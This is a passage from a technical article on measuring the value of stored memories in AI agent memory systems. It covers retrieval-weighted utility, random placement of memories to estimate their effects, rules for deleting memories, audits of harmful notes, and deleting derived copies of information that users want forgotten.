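The utilization failure rate of 4% to 8% is compatible with the coding agent's neglect of most relevant memories, because the first figure counts questions that went wrong and the second counts entries that had no visible use. The tasks also differ. A question about what someone said months ago can only be answered from the memory store, while a coding agent can read the code and run the tests. This fits the earlier experiments in which researchers blanked or corrupted stored notes. The notes mattered most when the agent had no other source for the same facts.

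### Retrieval probability times effect

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, combine the second and fourth facts in one formula. For a memory $m$ and a query $q$,

$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q)$$

$R$ is the set of memories that the search places in the context, and $U_R$ is the effect of a memory $m$ once it is retrieved. $U_R$ compares the answer's score when $m$ is forced into the context, replacing the lowest-ranked memory, with the score when $m$ is kept out and the next-ranked memory takes its slot. Both contexts contain the same number of memories, so the comparison separates the effect of $m$ from the effect of a longer context.

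The product follows because the model in such a system reads only what the search returns. When the search would not have returned $m$, the context is the same whether or not $m$ is in the store, so that case contributes nothing.

Suppose the invoice agent keeps its approval limit as a stored note, alongside a general note about formatting. Large invoices arrive in many different wordings. The search finds the limit for only 2% of them, but it finds the formatting note for 90%:

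| Note | Chance of retrieval | Effect once retrieved | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval limit | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Formatting | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Over 1,000 large invoices, the agent reads the limit 20 times, which changes 12 payments, and the formatting note 900 times, which changes 9. The two notes have nearly equal utility, although the agent retrieves the formatting note 45 times as often. If the search always found both, the limit would change 600 payments and the formatting note 10. The limit is retrieved too rarely, so it needs a better search or a fixed place in the context. The formatting note is already retrieved reliably, and removing it would change few payments. Neither utility nor the retrieval count is enough on its own to distinguish these situations.

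The retrieval probability is the extra factor that a stored note's expected effect needs, on top of the chance that an occasion arises.

### Why an unread memory always scores zero

If a memory has no chance of being retrieved, the product of its retrieval probability and its effect once retrieved is zero, whatever that effect would be. Collecting more logs won't help estimate the effect, because they will never contain a case in which the agent read the memory. Statisticians call this a violation of positivity, the requirement that every unit has some chance of receiving each treatment.

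Deleting memories from the store at random and checking whether the answers get worse can miss an important memory that ranks too low to be retrieved. Behnam and Wang show this with a question about which streaming service a user had started most recently. The answer was Disney+, and the evidence was a remark about a documentary the user had seen there during a free trial. The remark ranked 23rd out of 458 stored memories, and the context had room for six. The researchers ran 90 trials in which they dropped each memory with a probability of about 10%, and the remark never reached the context. It could have done so only if at least 17 of the 22 memories ranked above it were dropped in the same trial, which has a probability below one in a hundred million.

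The remark's estimated effect was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.000, but the trials had never tested the remark, so these figures are not evidence that it is useless. When the researchers placed it in the context six times, they estimated its effect at 0.704, with a standard error of 0.329. This second estimate does measure the remark's effect, but it is rough, with only six readings, and is only just over two standard errors from zero.

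Such memories are common. LongMemEval is a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, in which annotators have marked the messages that each question requires. For 30 questions that each need several messages, the search never returned 61 of the 113 required memories (54%). On LoCoMo, it never returned the required memory in 67% of 359 pairs of a question and a required memory. In a test of Mem0 with its default settings, the figure was 28%, but Mem0 returns 20 results per search instead of six, and the researchers had to guess which of its rewritten memories corresponded to which message.

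Using a larger context to recover the required memories that Mem0 missed would mean including a large share of all stored memories. The search would have to return 138 of about 291 to recover half of the missed memories, and 286 to recover 90%.

### Reserving places for random memories

Behnam and Wang's solution is to fill part of the context at random instead of by search. In their main test, the context has six slots. The search fills four, and the other two hold memories drawn at random from a pool of about 32. Over 90 trials there are 180 random placements, so each memory in the pool gets five or six. They fix the number of placements per memory in advance because, with independent draws, about a third of the pool would get fewer than five.

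The estimate is then a difference between two averages:

$$\hat U_R(m) = \text{mean score when } m \text{ was placed} - \text{mean score when it was not}$$

If $n$ of the $T$ trials included the memory, the variance of the difference in mean scores is $\sigma_+^2/n + \sigma_-^2/(T-n)$, where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of the scores with and without it. With $n = 6$ and $T = 90$, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the six trials with the memory, provided the two variances are similar. Because the researchers place memories at random, a tendency to appear with easy questions can't inflate a memory's estimated effect.

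The test of the estimates was whether required memories scored higher than the others. It used AUROC, the fraction of pairs in which a required memory outranks one that wasn't required, so guessing gives 0.5. Deleting memories from the store at random gave 0.54, and random placement gave 0.66.

The improvement comes from memories that the search doesn't usually return. For memories that it returned at least 80% of the time, the two methods scored 0.655 and 0.658. This is good evidence that the old estimates failed for lack of data, not because of how they were calculated.

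Required memories can also look harmful. The correct answer to one question about the total hours a user had spent on games was 140. A required message mentioned 10 hours on one game, and its estimated effect was −0.256. When the model had only part of the evidence, it tended to report that part as the total. On questions like these, about 20% of answers were correct before the search had returned every required memory, and 73% were correct once it had. Some of the utilization failures in the LoCoMo study may have the same cause, because that study ruled out a retrieval failure if even one relevant memory was retrieved.

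Random placement also can't measure the effect of a memory that the search returns on every trial, because there are no trials without it for comparison. One message about newborn twins, for example, was in the context all 90 times. Similarly, if the harness inserts a rule into every session, a log of those sessions can't show what the agent would do without it.

Answer quality fell slightly while the researchers were using the method to collect data. The average score for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.223 to 0.197, which could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from questions where the search had already found the right evidence and the random memories pushed some of it out.

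The size of the pool is a bigger obstacle. The researchers built the pool from the memories they knew were required, plus 20 that ranked highly and 10 chosen at random. A working system wouldn't know which memories were required. If the pool were the whole store of 487 memories, 90 trials would place each one 0.36 times on average, and 64% would never be placed. Placing each memory five times would take more than 1,200 trials for a single question. The researchers tried three practical rules for choosing a smaller pool, but the resulting pools contained almost none of the required memories.

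### What a good estimate leaves open

Unlike other mistakes, wrongly deleting a memory also ends any chance of learning what it was worth. Behnam and Wang therefore derive a rule that deletes a memory only when its estimated value is clearly negative. If the future benefit covers ten times as many queries as will pass before the next review, the estimate must be at least 0.9 standard errors below zero. A memory with no data has unlimited uncertainty, so the rule keeps it.

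With this rule, random placement led to 116 deletions, including 6 required memories. Random deletion from the store led to 138, including 15 required memories. Without the rule, deleting memories based on estimates from random placement would have removed 27 required memories out of 300. The counts are small, but the differences are in a plausible direction.

Much simpler rules did well in the same benchmark. The least-accessed memories included required ones at no more than 0.11 times the chance rate, compared with 0.97 times for the memories ranked lowest by utility estimates from random deletion. Required memories had about 1.9 times as many accesses as typical ones. I wouldn't extend these results to standing constraints, which may go unread for months before they matter.

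A memory's effect also depends on the query, which is a harder problem. On LoCoMo, where each conversation comes with many questions, the researchers filled all six slots at random and estimated each memory's effect separately for each question. The AUC was 0.78 when they applied an estimate to the same question, but fell to 0.58 when they pooled the estimates across questions.

Averaging explains most of this. Of 109 required memories, 77 were needed for just one question in 30. If a memory has an effect of 0.6 on that question and none on the other 29, its average effect is 0.02, which is hard to tell from zero. Taking the highest effect over all the questions avoids this problem, but nearly every memory helps with at least one question, so nothing of consequence was deleted under that rule and the contexts for 300 new questions did not change. A third option is to give more weight to past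 questions that resemble the next one, but the system has to choose what to delete before the next question arrives.

Behnam and Wang estimated effects on half of the questions and compared these summaries with what each memory contributed to the other half. No correlation was clearly above 0.1. Even the annotators' labels, which identify exactly which memories each new question needs, had a correlation of only 0.29 with the measured contributions, so it is fairer to compare the summaries' correlations with 0.29 than with 1. Behnam and Wang conclude that their method measures a memory's value for a given query but can't by itself determine what to keep. To decide that, a company also needs a forecast of what users will ask.

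### Looking for the memory behind a harm

An audit after something has gone wrong is easier in one respect, because the query is known. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from an observed harm and combines a removal score with a consistency graph to find the memory responsible. The two kinds of evidence can plausibly offset each other's weaknesses. Suppose the invoice agent has paid a supplier in the wrong currency, and its store contains two notes with the same mistake. Removing either note alone doesn't change the payment, so both get a removal score of zero. A graph that links notes about the same supplier would connect the two to each other and to any notes that disagree with them, and the auditor could then remove the pair together.

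Consistency alone is a weak clue to whether a memory entry is harmful, at least for ordinary mistakes. In the coding runs, the available evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful entries. Another 5 were irrelevant, but the agent followed them anyway. Ten entries that the evidence contradicted helped, for instance because testing a wrong suggestion revealed the real cause of a bug. Stores can also contain many contradictions that have never caused harm. When Behnam and Wang replayed 55 chat histories through Mem0, it added 11,651 memories and never updated or deleted one, so outdated facts stayed beside their replacements.

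Repeated runs are more informative. Two of MemGovern's cards produced 7 of its 10 harmful entries, and acting on either card did harm every time. One card described a repair that the project's developers had rejected in favour of another. Two other cards each helped with a task twice and harmed the same task once. A single bad run wouldn't have distinguished these from the cards that always did harm.

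These methods can only explain a harm that has already happened. Suppose the store contains a wrong note about a supplier that has not yet sent an invoice. No recorded payment depends on the note, so removing it and replaying any past run changes nothing. If no other note mentions the supplier, it also contradicts nothing in the store. The note would pass the audit and then cause an error with the first invoice. Finding it in advance requires either a test invoice from that supplier or a prediction made before the agent acts, as in DriftGuard, which raises many false alarms.

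### Deleting what a user wants forgotten

A user may also ask the system to forget something for reasons unrelated to its effect on the agent. Suppose a customer of the invoice company mentioned a medical condition while explaining a late payment, and now wants the system to forget it. The message is easy to delete, but the system may already have written other texts based on it. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and stores them in its own words, and TencentDB builds principles and procedures from conversations in the background. The condition could also appear in a compaction summary or the plan file.

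Such derived texts can stay in use long after the conversation that produced them. Xu and colleagues traced the origins of helpful memories. All 194 of Mem0's helpful memories came from earlier tasks in the same run, typically 40 to 53 tasks before the agent benefited from them. For TencentDB, they could trace 138 of 143, and 13 of those came from work on a different software project. Deleting only the original conversations would have left all of these memories in place.

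Derived copies are hard to find without a record of where each one came from. Behnam and Wang had this problem when matching chat messages to Mem0's rewritten versions. They used two automatic methods, one that looked for shared numbers and names and one that compared meanings. When the methods searched the whole store, they picked the same memory for only 22% of messages. Agreement rose to 69% when the researchers used a log of which memories Mem0 had created while processing each message, which cut the candidates from about 300 to an average of 4. Behnam and Wang were measuring retrieval, but a deletion request poses the same matching problem, and a missed copy would do more harm. Deleting every candidate would remove more than the user asked for, while deleting only the best match would sometimes leave the sensitive text in place.

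Deletion is harder when a system merges notes from two customers into one. If the first customer was promised deletion, keeping the merged note breaks that promise, but deleting it removes something the second customer may want to keep. Someone would have to rewrite the note, ideally from the remaining sources. A system that lists the sources of every derived text could at least find the notes that need rewriting.

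Effect scores can't show whether the deletion worked. If the agent behaves the same way afterward, the information may never have affected it, or the agent may still be getting it from a copy. The medical condition probably never changed a payment, so its score would be zero before and after the deletion. But the user worries that the text could be exposed, and a memory that current searches never return can still turn up when somebody words a request differently or reads the store directly. Privacy depends on whether the information is recoverable, which earlier sections distinguished from whether the agent uses it.

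The checks should therefore look for the information itself. An auditor can trace each derived text to its sources, search the stores, summaries and files for rewordings, and ask the agent directly in several different ways. The agent's failure to answer is the weakest evidence that the information is gone, because the agent's search may have missed the memory. On LongMemEval, the search missed more than half of the memories that the questions required, although all of them were still in the store.
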